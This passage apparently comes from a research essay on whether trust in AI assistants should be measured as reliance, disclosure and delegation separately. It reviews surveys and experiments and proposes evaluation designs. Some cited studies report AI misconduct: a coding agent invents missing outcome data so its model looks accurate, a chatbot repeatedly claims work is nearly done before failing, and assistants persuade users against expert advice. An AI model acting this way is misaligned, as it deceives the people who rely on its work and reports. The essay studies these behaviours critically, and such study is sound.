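Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy were the main influence on whether people accepted an AI's output. Their 240 participants made 7,200 decisions in grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed between tasks. They report in the abstract that confident people delegated less at a given level of belief, but contradict this in the introduction, where they report no such effect.

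Beliefs also carried over between tasks. If someone finished one task believing the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate, they expected 3 to 4 points more accuracy in the next. As people gained experience within a task, they updated their beliefs at about half the rate that Biswas and colleagues calculated for an ideal reasoner. A user could therefore give an assistant too much authority over travel because it was good at grammar, which would make different trusting behaviours correlated. However, the experiment didn't involve buying or sending anything, so it provides evidence about reliance and only indirectly about giving an agent authority to act.

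*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults about complete tasks. Each person rated everyday scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, for how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

Each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, after adjusting for privacy concern, expected savings and other factors. Privacy concern had almost no association with delegation (0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043). Even at the lower end of that interval, someone extremely worried about privacy would want only about 0.14 points less delegation than someone with no worries.

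Privacy could still matter, because the model compares people with equal trust in the agent. If privacy worries reduce trust, their effect will appear as part of the effect of trust. Respondents also gave no data to these imaginary agents. The trust question was how far they trusted the agent to complete the same task, which is close to asking whether they would want it to do the task.

People may also keep a task for reasons unrelated to trust. Someone who enjoys inventing characters, for example, might refuse to delegate that task to an AI they consider competent. Respondents who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Kim and colleagues observed 16 comic authors, whose plans for future delegation differed from their current practice in 28 of 48 cases. In 23 of those cases, they planned to delegate less. Ten of the 16 complained of losing agency.

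Some survey respondents wrote that they wanted the AI to do most of a task and leave them the final decision. One wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the comments explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control. The students who had just watched an agent send an email were far more insistent on control, perhaps because the survey respondents were only imagining an agent and had no reason to think about approvals.

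People's stated willingness to delegate can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* studied 20 professionals who had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data deliberately omitted any record of who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent that information from the same figures it then used for prediction, so the model's accuracy looked impressive but was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained this error.

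Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. Those who actually delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid work. More trusting participants felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, the researchers present these as preliminary findings to test in larger studies.

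Expertise may affect reliance and delegation differently. Experienced dermatologists were less willing to follow an AI's advice, whereas users whom Anthropic rated as experts prompted about 12 actions per instruction to Claude Code, compared with about five for novices. Part of that gap arises because the ratings depended on how precisely people framed their instructions, and precise instructions let an agent work for longer. In the data task, the professionals with more expertise also resisted handing over important decisions. These findings are compatible if experts delegate the work but still make the important decisions themselves.

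On the four tests for separate dimensions, these studies offer some evidence that reliance and delegation have different causes, but little on whether they have different consequences. None of the studies gave the same people separate scales for reliance and delegation, so they can't show how strongly the two correlate after correcting for measurement error, or whether two factors fit the data better than one. Delegation deserves its own measure because it exposes people to different harms, but whether it also rests on its own kind of trust is still unsettled.

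### Delegation that requires disclosure

An agent needs access to an account before it can send messages from it. A dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, and Ortiz reports that the dot can sign in to websites through a password manager. Just before Muse's launch, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that the agent would track expenses on users' bank accounts. Anthropic reports that in 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials or access.

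This kind of access exposes more than a conversation does. The patient chose to mention her addiction, but if she connects her inbox, she also shares every old message from her clinic, including ones she has forgotten. Several of the students who asked OpenClaw to find a tuition deadline were uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents in the same folder. Access can also expose other people's information. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory may take in details about users' friends, family and contacts.

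This dependence can make disclosure and delegation look like one kind of trust. Suppose that half of 400 people would share their inbox with an assistant and half would let it send messages, and that the two attitudes are unrelated. Then 100 people are willing to do both, and only they delegate. Suppose also that, of the 100 who would share but not delegate, 50 connect their inbox just to get summaries. In total, 100 people disclose and delegate, 50 only disclose, nobody only delegates and 250 do neither. The correlation between the two behaviours is:

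(100 × 250 − 50 × 0) / √(100 × 300 × 150 × 250) = 0.75

A researcher who saw only this behaviour might conclude that a single attitude lay behind both, although the example contains two unrelated attitudes. News of a data breach could mislead the researcher in a similar way, because people who disconnected their inboxes would also stop delegating, even if they thought the agent wrote emails as well as before.

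An experiment could separate reluctance to disclose from reluctance to delegate by offering everyone the same errand with different amounts of access. Some people would have to give the agent their card number, and others would give it a single-use payment code for a fixed amount. If many more people delegated with the code, reluctance to disclose would explain much of the reluctance to delegate. If both groups delegated at similar rates, the obstacle would more likely be the prospect of an agent spending their money.

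## Studies that measure reliance and disclosure together

Finding out whether people who rely on an assistant also confide in it requires measuring both behaviours in the same people. Few studies of AI do this. The largest are surveys led by Nicole Gillespie, which record people's intentions to rely on AI and to disclose information to it, the two behaviours that Gillespie's earlier inventory separated among colleagues.

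### Willingness to rely and willingness to share

In 2020 Gillespie's team asked 6,054 people how willing they were to rely on AI systems and to share information with them. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Five Country Study* (2021) gave separate figures for the two. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), randomly assigning each person to answer about one of four kinds of AI. Jaidka and Cai cited this survey on the gap between use and trust.

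| Survey | Kind of AI | Willing to rely | Willing to share information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AI in general | 30% | 26% |
| 2021 | Human resources | 25% | 24% |
| 2021 | Healthcare | 35% | 40% |
| 2025 | Healthcare | 48% | 57% |

The 2021 figures partly fit the idea that a single level of trust determines both reliance and sharing. People were most willing to rely on healthcare AI and to share information with it, and human resources AI came last on both. But more people were willing to share than to rely in healthcare, while fewer were elsewhere, which a single level of trust does not explain by itself. Under the rule of Mayer and colleagues, if sharing is the riskier act, fewer people should be willing to share than to rely for every kind of AI.

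Someone who thinks trust is a single level can reply that the risks differ. A patient expects a medical system to need her symptoms, whereas a hiring system might use the same facts against her. That reply is harder to make about the experiments by Gill et al., which changed the colleague but kept the risky acts the same.

The gaps in the 2021 survey are also small. A gap of one percentage point could be due to chance. Gaps of four or five points are less likely to be due to chance in a survey of this size, but people may have had quite different information in mind for each kind of AI.

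The reversal did not recur in 2025. Gillespie and colleagues mention in an endnote that people were more willing to share information with each kind of AI in the study than to rely on it, but they give figures only for healthcare. They attribute the healthcare gap to patients routinely sharing information to get care, which cannot explain the gap for hiring systems or chatbots. The question wording might explain the gap, because the researchers mention a benefit in a sample question about sharing (enabling the AI "to perform a service or task for you") but not in the matching question about relying.

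Readers can learn little from such percentages about whether the same people are willing to do both. In the 2021 healthcare figures, anywhere from none to all of the 35% who would rely might be among the 40% who would share, so the correlation between the two answers could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.90.

### Surveys that combine the answers

Gillespie and colleagues combined seven questions about relying, sharing and trusting into one scale, and their headline finding is that 46% of people are willing to trust AI. The University of Queensland's 2023 survey, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, also led with a single figure, reporting that 61% of people were ambivalent about trusting AI or unwilling to trust it. In their methodological appendix, Gillespie and colleagues state that they examined the dimensionality of their scales, meaning how many separate things each one measures, but they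 give no factor analysis there.

They do report that every scale was reliable, with values from 0.81 to 0.96. High reliability is easy to mistake for proof that a scale measures one thing. Suppose a scale has three questions about relying and three about sharing. Each question correlates at 0.8 with the others on the same behaviour and at 0.5 with those on the other behaviour. The average of the 15 correlations is 0.62, which gives:

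reliability = 6 × 0.62 / (1 + 5 × 0.62), or about 0.91

Most researchers would call that excellent, yet the two underlying factors correlate at only 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

The survey also found that some 65% of people had confidence in AI's technical ability, compared with 52% for its safety, security and ethics. People thus distinguish between the two qualities that should matter most for reliance and disclosure. Yet more people were willing to share information with AI than to rely on it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that belief in ability produces reliance and belief in safety produces disclosure, because the survey measured belief in safety and willingness to share on different scales.

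A better test would be whether belief in ability predicts reliance more strongly than it predicts disclosure, and whether belief in safety predicts disclosure more strongly than it predicts reliance. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.79 between overall perceived trustworthiness and overall trust, which doesn't test this. Their data could be used to do so, since each respondent answered all the questions.

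The same data might show whether reliance and disclosure change together over time. Gillespie and colleagues had already surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and the end of 2024, average willingness to rely fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. They published no matching trend for sharing, so the effect of ChatGPT's arrival on disclosure remains unknown.

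Their questions to employees come closer to measuring behaviour. Two in three said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and almost half admitted to breaking company policy on AI and to uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Both kinds of carelessness are common, but these percentages again don't show how many people were careless in both ways. Uploading a customer list also puts the customers and the employer at more risk than the employee, so it may be weak evidence of how willing people are to disclose personal information.

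For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 people in the United States and combined the answers to three questions about trust into one score. They also asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and used language models to score the answers for warmth, competence and human-likeness. "A friend" scores higher on human-likeness than "a library", for example. These scores, together with the most common metaphors, explained 21% of the variance in trust and 18% in willingness to adopt AI.

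Warmth and competence both predicted trust. We would expect this result if both contributed to a general attitude of trust, but also if warmth increased only willingness to confide and competence increased only willingness to rely, because an increase in either would raise a combined score.

### Five days of conversation

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by researchers at Google DeepMind, comes closest to a direct test on AI users. In the trial, 992 people discussed personal relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. The first kept nothing from earlier days, the second received a summary of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire.

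The researchers measured disclosure by counting the personal details in participants' messages and asking participants how much they had disclosed. To measure reliance, they had participants look for new uses for a household object after the last session, with suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers, so accepting an impossible suggestion seemed likely to cost them money. The researchers also asked participants each day how ready they were to take the AI's advice.

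| Measure | Change per day, all versions | Effect of memory | Effect of profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Measured once | Not significant | Not significant |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Measured once | 0.48 more | Not significant |
| Stated readiness to take advice | Up 0.08 | Lower on day one | Lower on day one, then a faster rise |
| Personal details in messages | Up 0.16 | A faster rise, by 0.10 a day | No significant difference on average |
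| Self-reported disclosure | Up 0.11 | Not significant | Not significant |

In a test planned in advance, Akbulut and colleagues found that personalisation increased neither the number of impossible suggestions people accepted nor the amount they reported disclosing. These results are consistent with either a single form of trust or several, because a factor that changes neither behaviour cannot show whether the two can change independently.

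The daily changes are better evidence for a shared factor. As the week went on, people felt closer to the AI, thought it more competent, disclosed more and said they were readier to take its advice. Familiarity may have raised a general trust that increased both disclosure and readiness to take advice. But the trial had no group that spent the week without an AI, and the topic changed daily. If everyone had the topics in the same order, more personal topics towards the end could have drawn out more details. The analyses also compare averages across versions and days, and do not test whether the people who disclosed more also relied more.

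People disclosed details faster to an AI that remembered earlier conversations, perhaps because it could ask follow-up questions about them. Memory did not speed up the rise in their readiness to take advice, whereas the profile did. This difference suggests that disclosure and reliance are separate, but people in the memory group also accepted more plausible suggestions, which suggests a link. All of these findings come from exploratory tests with no correction for the number of tests, and the effects are small, so they are not clear evidence for either view.

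People's views about what is acceptable changed much more unevenly. After the five days of conversation, agreement that it is fine to share intimate information with AI had risen by 0.74 points, more than four times the 0.17-point rise for seeking advice from it. Approval of seeking advice may have had less room to rise, since people who sign up for a study of AI advice probably approve of it already.

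### Warmth and competence in an assistant

Among colleagues, competence affected reliance far more than it affected disclosure, while having a bond with a colleague had a large effect on disclosure. To make a fair comparison for AI assistants, researchers would need to make an assistant warmer or more competent and measure both reliance and disclosure each time. Recent experiments on warmth measured what people decided but not what they disclosed.

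For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question and got three wrong. For some participants it was warm, using emojis and opening with "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

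The odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (*p* = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result, but the effect on right answers was nearly the same, at 1.9 times the odds (*p* = 0.06). Warmth seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. This is uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

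The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers, and neither did whether the answers were right. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 did so for none. People who generally trusted chatbots more checked less and agreed more with both right and wrong answers.

In a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the same team of Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people in the UK whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. Neither the assistant's warmth nor its references to the person's job or hobbies made a detectable difference to this measure of reliance.

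The same participants rated their *competent trust* and *emotional trust* in the assistant, which correspond closely to cognition-based and affect-based trust. Only competent trust predicted whether people followed the assistant. This matches the stronger link between competence and reliance among colleagues, but the two ratings correlated at about 0.77, so their effects are hard to separate. Participants also gave the ratings after making their decision, so some may have judged the assistant competent because they had just followed it.

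Emojis and praise are a weak substitute for a bond, and participants used the program for only a few minutes, so the experiments cannot show whether real attachment to an assistant would increase reliance.

*Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) cites experiments in which people disclosed more after a chatbot had disclosed something about itself, although the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's remark was relevant and seemed appropriate. The sympathetic chatbots in the trial by Zhan and colleagues fit this pattern, although they also asked more questions. Social behaviour by a chatbot can apparently increase disclosure, but without a measure of reliance in the same experiments, nobody can tell whether it increases disclosure more than reliance.

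### When disclosure increases reliance

Reliance and disclosure might also go together because one causes the other. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and the market data supported several rankings equally well. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographic details and values.

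This framing raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking. It did not detectably raise participants' ratings of how correct, intelligent or trustworthy the AI was. Matching the AI's conversational style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

The flood experiment also used personal information, but this had no detectable effect on decisions. The results may differ because an analogy from someone's hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget, whereas a person's values bear directly on whether to prefer growth or safety in a stock.

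An AI needs to know something about a user to tailor its arguments to them. A user who has talked about money worries for months may receive more persuasive financial advice than a stranger would, and follow it more often, without trusting the AI any more. Reliance can also lead to disclosure, as when a patient mentions her addiction to get a safer answer. Either process could make disclosure and reliance correlate strongly in ordinary use, so a high correlation would be poor evidence that one attitude lay behind both.

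The four tests for separate dimensions therefore give no firm answer for AI. For the first two tests, none of these surveys and experiments reports a correlation between reliance and disclosure, corrected or uncorrected, or compares a one-factor model with a two-factor model. There is some evidence on causes. In one experiment, the framing of arguments changed reliance without changing trust, but the experiment did not measure disclosure. The evidence on consequences is even weaker. Gillespie and colleagues found that overall trust correlated at 0.48 with how often people used AI, but this does not show whether willingness to rely and willingness to share lead to different kinds of use.

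### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would vary an assistant's accuracy and its operator's data protection independently, and record reliance, disclosure and delegation in every participant. One assistant might be right on 90% of questions and another on 60%, and a practice round would let participants see this for themselves. With each assistant, the researchers would delete some conversations at the end of the session and keep others for a year. They would have to follow the policies they described, and could use a short quiz to confirm that participants had understood them.

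In the reliance task, participants would answer several dozen questions before and after seeing the advice, and would be paid for correct final answers. That should give less noisy scores than the study of dermatologists did. In the delegation task, participants would choose whether to spend part of their bonus in an online shop themselves or authorise the assistant to spend it with a single-use payment code.

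Studies of disclosure need to measure both intention and behaviour. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) offers a model, combining seven questions about willingness to confide in chatbots with a classification of people's actual messages into three levels: no mention of oneself, a mention without sensitive content, and sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. The researchers could check some of the details against facts already on file, as in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

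If one level of trust lies behind all three behaviours, the results should follow a simple pattern. Suppose accuracy raises that trust by *a* and data protection raises it by *p*. Each behaviour responds to trust with its own sensitivity, *k*, so accuracy changes the behaviour by *ka* and data protection changes it by *kp*. Dividing one by the other removes *k*:

effect of accuracy / effect of data protection = *ka* / *kp* = *a* / *p*

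If a single level of trust determines reliance, disclosure and delegation, the ratio between the effects of any two features of an assistant should be the same for all three, even if people are much more cautious about one than another. For example, suppose accuracy raises reliance by 0.6 standard deviations and disclosure by 0.3, and data protection raises disclosure by 0.2. Data protection should then raise reliance by 0.4. If it leaves reliance unchanged, a single level of trust cannot explain the results.

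The workers in Study 3 by Gill and colleagues would have failed this test by a wide margin. Competence had 2.7 times as large an effect as a bond on reliance, but only 0.2 times as large an effect as a bond on disclosure. The test assumes that behaviour rises steadily with trust, so it could give a misleading result if most people already disclosed everything or nothing.

Like the patient, people may tell an accurate assistant more just to get a better answer, and the researchers could mistake this for an effect of trust. To tell the two apart, they could include some conversations in which personal details would improve the answer and others in which they would not. If accuracy increased disclosure only where the details were useful, people were probably seeking a better answer. An increase in both kinds of conversation would suggest a more general trust.

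This experiment would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between accuracy's effect on reliance and its effect on disclosure, assuming the two outcomes correlate at 0.5. That sample is feasible, since Akbulut and colleagues retained more participants than that over five days. If each assistant had a warm and a neutral version, the experiment could also test whether a bond affects disclosure more than reliance, as it did in most of the comparisons between coworkers.

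## Whether an evaluation should report one trust score or several

Until someone runs such an experiment, a company testing a new version of its assistant has to report trust without knowing how closely reliance, disclosure and delegation move together. The case for separate scores does not require them to be independent. It has three premises:

1. Reliance, disclosure and delegation expose people to different harms.
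2. They have partly different causes.
3. The right amount of each depends on different facts about the assistant and its operator.

If these are true, an average of the three behaviours cannot show whether users' trust is deserved, or what to change if it isn't.

Almost everyone would agree that the harms differ, but a single score could still cover them, just as one insurance premium covers a house against both fire and burglary. To set that premium, however, the insurer has to estimate each risk separately and put a price on it, and nobody has an established way to price the harm from a leaked confession.

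There is good evidence that reliance and disclosure have different causes among colleagues, where competence affected reliance far more than disclosure, but the evidence for AI is weaker. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot described as forgetting each conversation with one described as remembering. People felt more comfortable sharing emotions with the forgetful one, but only if it asked about emotions before it asked about facts. Forgetting gives people no reason to think a chatbot's answers are more accurate, so it could plausibly affect disclosure without affecting reliance. However, the experiment did not measure reliance, and people who feel more comfortable sharing emotions may not actually share more.

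The third premise matters most because it doesn't depend on users' psychology. How far to rely on an assistant depends on how often it is right when the user is wrong. How much to disclose depends on whether the details improve the answer and on what the operator does with them. How much to delegate depends on whether the agent follows its instructions and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. These factors can change separately. For example, a company can make its model better at medicine without changing how long it stores conversations.

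Experiments on trust attitudes in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) show how a single score can hide what needs fixing. Participants read about an AI assistant that helped them choose a phone plan. In one study, the assistant had previously recommended either a good plan or one with poor reception. In another, it had either ranked plans by quality or put companies that paid for top placement first without saying so. Participants then filled in the Trust in Automation Scale, a widely used 12-item questionnaire.

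Average trust was 3.38 out of 7 after the bad recommendation and 5.03 after the good one. It was 2.83 after the hidden advertising and 5.09 after the honest ranking. The scale detected both faults, but an evaluator who saw only a score of about 3 could not tell whether the company needed better data on reception or had to stop selling the top spots on its list.

### Two users with the same average

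Suppose Maya scores 6 out of 7 for reliance and 2 for disclosure, while Tom scores 2 for reliance and 6 for disclosure. Suppose the assistant and its operator deserve a 4 for both reliance and disclosure.

| | Reliance | Disclosure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Tom | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Deserved | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Maya accepts answers she should check and withholds details that would improve them, while Tom ignores good advice and confides too much. Their averages make both users look perfectly calibrated, even though they need opposite help. Telling Maya to trust the assistant less might correct her reliance, but it would make her even more guarded.

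The averages mislead because each user's errors cancel out. Maya's are +2 and −2, and Tom's are −2 and +2. Averaging the sizes of the errors, without their signs, gives 2 for each user, which reveals a problem but still doesn't distinguish Maya from Tom.

Now suppose the assistant is very accurate but its operator is careless with data, so the assistant deserves a 6 for reliance and the operator a 2 for disclosure. Maya's scores match these, and Tom's are each off by 4 points, although none of the averages has changed. With separate scores, we can tell Maya and Tom apart, but we also need a standard for the right level of trust to know who needs help.

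### A warmer persona

Suppose a company gives its assistant a warmer persona. Users' average disclosure rises from 3 to 4, and their reliance stays at 5. The average of the two rises from 4 to 4.5, which a manager could easily read as a general gain in trust. The average would have risen by the same amount if both behaviours had gone up by half a point, or if reliance had gone up by a point and disclosure had not changed. If the average also included delegation, and delegation had not changed, the rise would be only a third of a point and easier to overlook.

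The persona does not protect the information users confide. The extra disclosure is an improvement only if users had been withholding something the assistant needed.

The disclosure half of this example is realistic. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported sharing more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had told a chatbot about their grief, and felt understood because it recalled earlier conversations. A few only typed, because they thought they might get absorbed in a spoken conversation and reveal more than they meant to. These are participants' own explanations, and there was no comparison group, but they agree with the experiments in which a chatbot's social behaviour increased disclosure.

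It is less certain that warmth has no effect on reliance. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues did not detect an effect of warmth on people's decisions. When the assistant made no reference to a person's background, warmth made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. But their experiment with factual questions gave some sign that people agree more with a warm chatbot. Even if reliance did rise a little, a composite score would be misleading as long as disclosure rose by a different amount.

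### The case for a general factor

People who score high on one kind of trust often score high on others, and an overall score can predict who will use AI. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), overall trust correlated with how often people said they used generative AI (0.44) and with how important they said it was to them (0.59).

Three statements may be enough to produce a single trust score. McGrath and colleagues shortened the Trust in Automation Scale to three statements, which people use to rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they feel able to trust it. In one test, participants' background, their general readiness to trust and the assistant's described performance together explained 63% of the variance in intention to follow its recommendations. Adding the three ratings raised this to 85%.

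Kinds of trust that seem distinct in theory can also turn out to be the same in practice. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tried to measure benevolence and integrity separately, as the theory of Mayer and colleagues suggests, but merged them because they correlated at 0.966.

These results reasonably support using a single score to forecast adoption. They are weaker evidence about the three behaviours. A correlation of 0.44 leaves about 81% of the variance in use unexplained. The 85% figure is so high partly because "The AI assistant is reliable" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are nearly the same question. Those participants were not asked about disclosure or delegation, such as whether they would tell the assistant about their debts or let it sign the phone contract.

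A more specific attitude may also be a better predictor than a general one. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* cites research in which comfort with delegating contributed more than trust did to how skilfully people worked with agents.

An evaluation can report separate scores even if they share a general factor. Pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in languages, and an average grade helps to predict who will go to university. Schools still report each subject separately because teachers need to know which one a pupil is failing.

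### Too many questionnaires

Researchers have reason to be wary of another set of trust scales. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, Razin and Feigh (2023) found 62 different questionnaires in 173 experiments on trust in machines. A third of the experiments used a questionnaire that the experimenters had written themselves. About a quarter of the 62 questionnaires had no reported test of reliability or validity, and another quarter had only a single measure of internal consistency.

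Much of the variety among the questionnaires was in the names of their factors. Razin and Feigh sorted the contents of the better-tested questionnaires into ten factors, such as trust in a machine's capability (in 19 of 25 questionnaires), affective trust (15) and intention to use the machine (12). None of the ten factors is for disclosure, and privacy appears only as a possible part of a machine's capability or of the belief that it will respect laws and norms.

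The field is crowded mostly with questionnaires about why people trust machines, so a measure of disclosure would fill a gap. Evaluators can reuse some existing questions. Gillespie's inventory already has items on disclosure. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative ways of relying on AI. For delegation, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* measures, for each task, both how far people trust an agent with it and how far they want the agent to take the lead.

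The complaint about overlapping scales still supports a useful rule, that anyone proposing a new score should show it measures something new. A better fit for several factors than for one is weak evidence of that. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports that a model with three kinds of trust fitted the answers of 479 people much better than a model with one. But three of the statements behind one factor begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could". Razin and Feigh warn that similarly worded items tend to cluster, which can produce a factor that reflects only their phrasing. Those statements also concern what would raise people's trust, not how much they have.

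A stricter test estimates how strongly two scales would correlate without measurement error and counts them as separate only if the estimate is below 0.90. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), a study of 270 people, perceived ability and integrity passed at 0.68. Benevolence and integrity, at 0.966 in the study of persuasion, exceed that limit. Reliance and disclosure among colleagues, at 0.66 to 0.79 after correction, would pass, but nobody yet knows whether delegation would.

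### Short surveys

Many studies have room for only one or two questions about trust. Razin and Feigh found that about one in eight experiments used a single question and about as many used two. McGrath and colleagues shortened their scale because a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may change how they do it.

But three questions about one general attitude take as long as one question each about reliance, disclosure and delegation. The price of the second option is more noise. If the questions on a scale are equally good, its reliability depends on the number of questions, *k*, and the reliability of each, *q*:

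reliability of the scale = *kq* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)

If three questions together have a reliability of 0.90, one alone has 0.75, since 3 × 0.75 / (1 + 2 × 0.75) = 0.90. The number of participants needed to detect a given difference between two assistants grows as reliability falls, so a survey with single questions would need 1.2 times as many people (0.90/0.75). That increase is manageable when comparing groups, but the lower reliability is a bigger problem when judging one person, because a single careless answer can change the result.

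### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would object to any trust score. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument. Trusting someone means expecting them to act out of goodwill or honour a commitment. A chatbot has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but it is a mistake to speak of trusting it.

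*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) collects several replies. People may trust an assistant indirectly, by trusting those who built and tested it. They may also experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know they are talking to a machine. Everett and colleagues add that participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", though this is evidence of how people talk, not of whether they are right.

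Manzini and colleagues also argue that AI is too unpredictable for mere reliance, which rests on regular past performance, and that this uncertainty makes trust possible. This seems the weakest reply, because the weather is also unpredictable and people don't feel betrayed by it.

An evaluation doesn't have to settle whether people can trust an AI assistant or only rely on it. A patient who swallows two pills on an assistant's advice risks her health either way. If philosophers are right that people can only rely on a machine, the argument for separate scores gets stronger. A user merely relies on the model's answers, but a company can make promises and break them, so a user who confides in its product may be trusting the company in the full sense. Averaging the scores would then mix reliance on a thing with trust in people.

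The objection gives evaluators a reason to choose plain labels, such as "wrong answers accepted" instead of "trust". Everett and colleagues report a worry that calling AI trustworthy moves responsibility from the companies to the machines.

### People who use AI without trusting it

Research on why people keep using chatbots raises a different challenge. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) used video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices to study 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The users mostly said they kept using AI because of what it made them feel able to do, and serious errors did little to change their habit.

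A business owner whom Beacock and colleagues call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the slides herself but kept using the chatbot, partly because she felt it had helped her leave a religious cult. A medical student called Sal, who got a false figure in a conversation about investing, said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

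Beacock and colleagues conclude that the usual theories of trust may no longer explain how people behave with conversational AI. If so, reliance, disclosure and delegation might not be forms of trust, and splitting a trust score into these three would produce three mislabelled scores.

The study supports a narrower conclusion. It recruited people who used a chatbot every day, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error. Participants were also early adopters, and few people had agents at the time. The most important limitation is that the study is about continued use. Rhonda kept using the chatbot, but we can't infer from this whether she would again leave a presentation to it until the night before. Another participant, Teddy, accepted a small chance of error when he thought a mistake would do little harm, which is close to Mayer and colleagues' rule of weighing trust against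 risk.

Still, the findings are a good reason not to treat behaviour as a direct measure of attitude. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends, called her chatbot her nutritionist, her advisor and her "big sister". She asked it about her diet, her grief and an abusive manager. Beacock and colleagues saw this pattern most in people whose lives were unstable. Someone like Angela might score high on both reliance and disclosure partly because she has few other people to turn to, but a composite score would record only high trust.

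### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues would divide trust by its grounds instead of by what people do. They ask whether users have good reason to believe in the *competence* of the assistant and its developer, meaning their ability to do what users expect, and in their *alignment* with users' values and interests. This gives four questions:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
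| Assistant | Does it get drug interactions right? | Does it pursue what the patient wants? |
| Developer | Can the company test the model and secure its servers? | Does the company profit at the patient's expense? |

Their notion of alignment covers both benevolence and integrity, which fits the finding that people's ratings of the two can be almost impossible to tell apart.

The scheme is better than a set of behaviour scores at locating a fault. If reliance falls, the cause may be worse answers, which engineers would need to fix, or a news story about hidden advertising, which would call for a different business model. But the four answers don't show what users do. People may ignore an assistant that is competent and aligned, or tell their secrets to one that is neither. An evaluation needs both divisions, because the behaviours show how much people risk and the grounds help to show how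 much they should risk.

Manzini and colleagues call trust justified if a person has good reasons for it, given the evidence they have. A user can meet that standard and still come to harm. Character.AI's privacy policy, for example, gave users a reason to feel safe. An evaluation should therefore compare users' behaviour with the facts and record separately whether users could have known those facts, so that they aren't blamed for believing what the company told them.

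### An evaluation with separate scores

An evaluator could give each participant one task for each behaviour, with a matching question about attitude and a standard for the right level.

| | Task | Attitude question | Appropriate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Answer questions before and after advice, some of it wrong | When you and the assistant disagree, how often is it right? | Accept right advice and reject wrong advice |
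| Disclosure | Get help with a real problem of one's own | How safe from misuse is what you tell it? | Share what improves the answer and is worth the risk |
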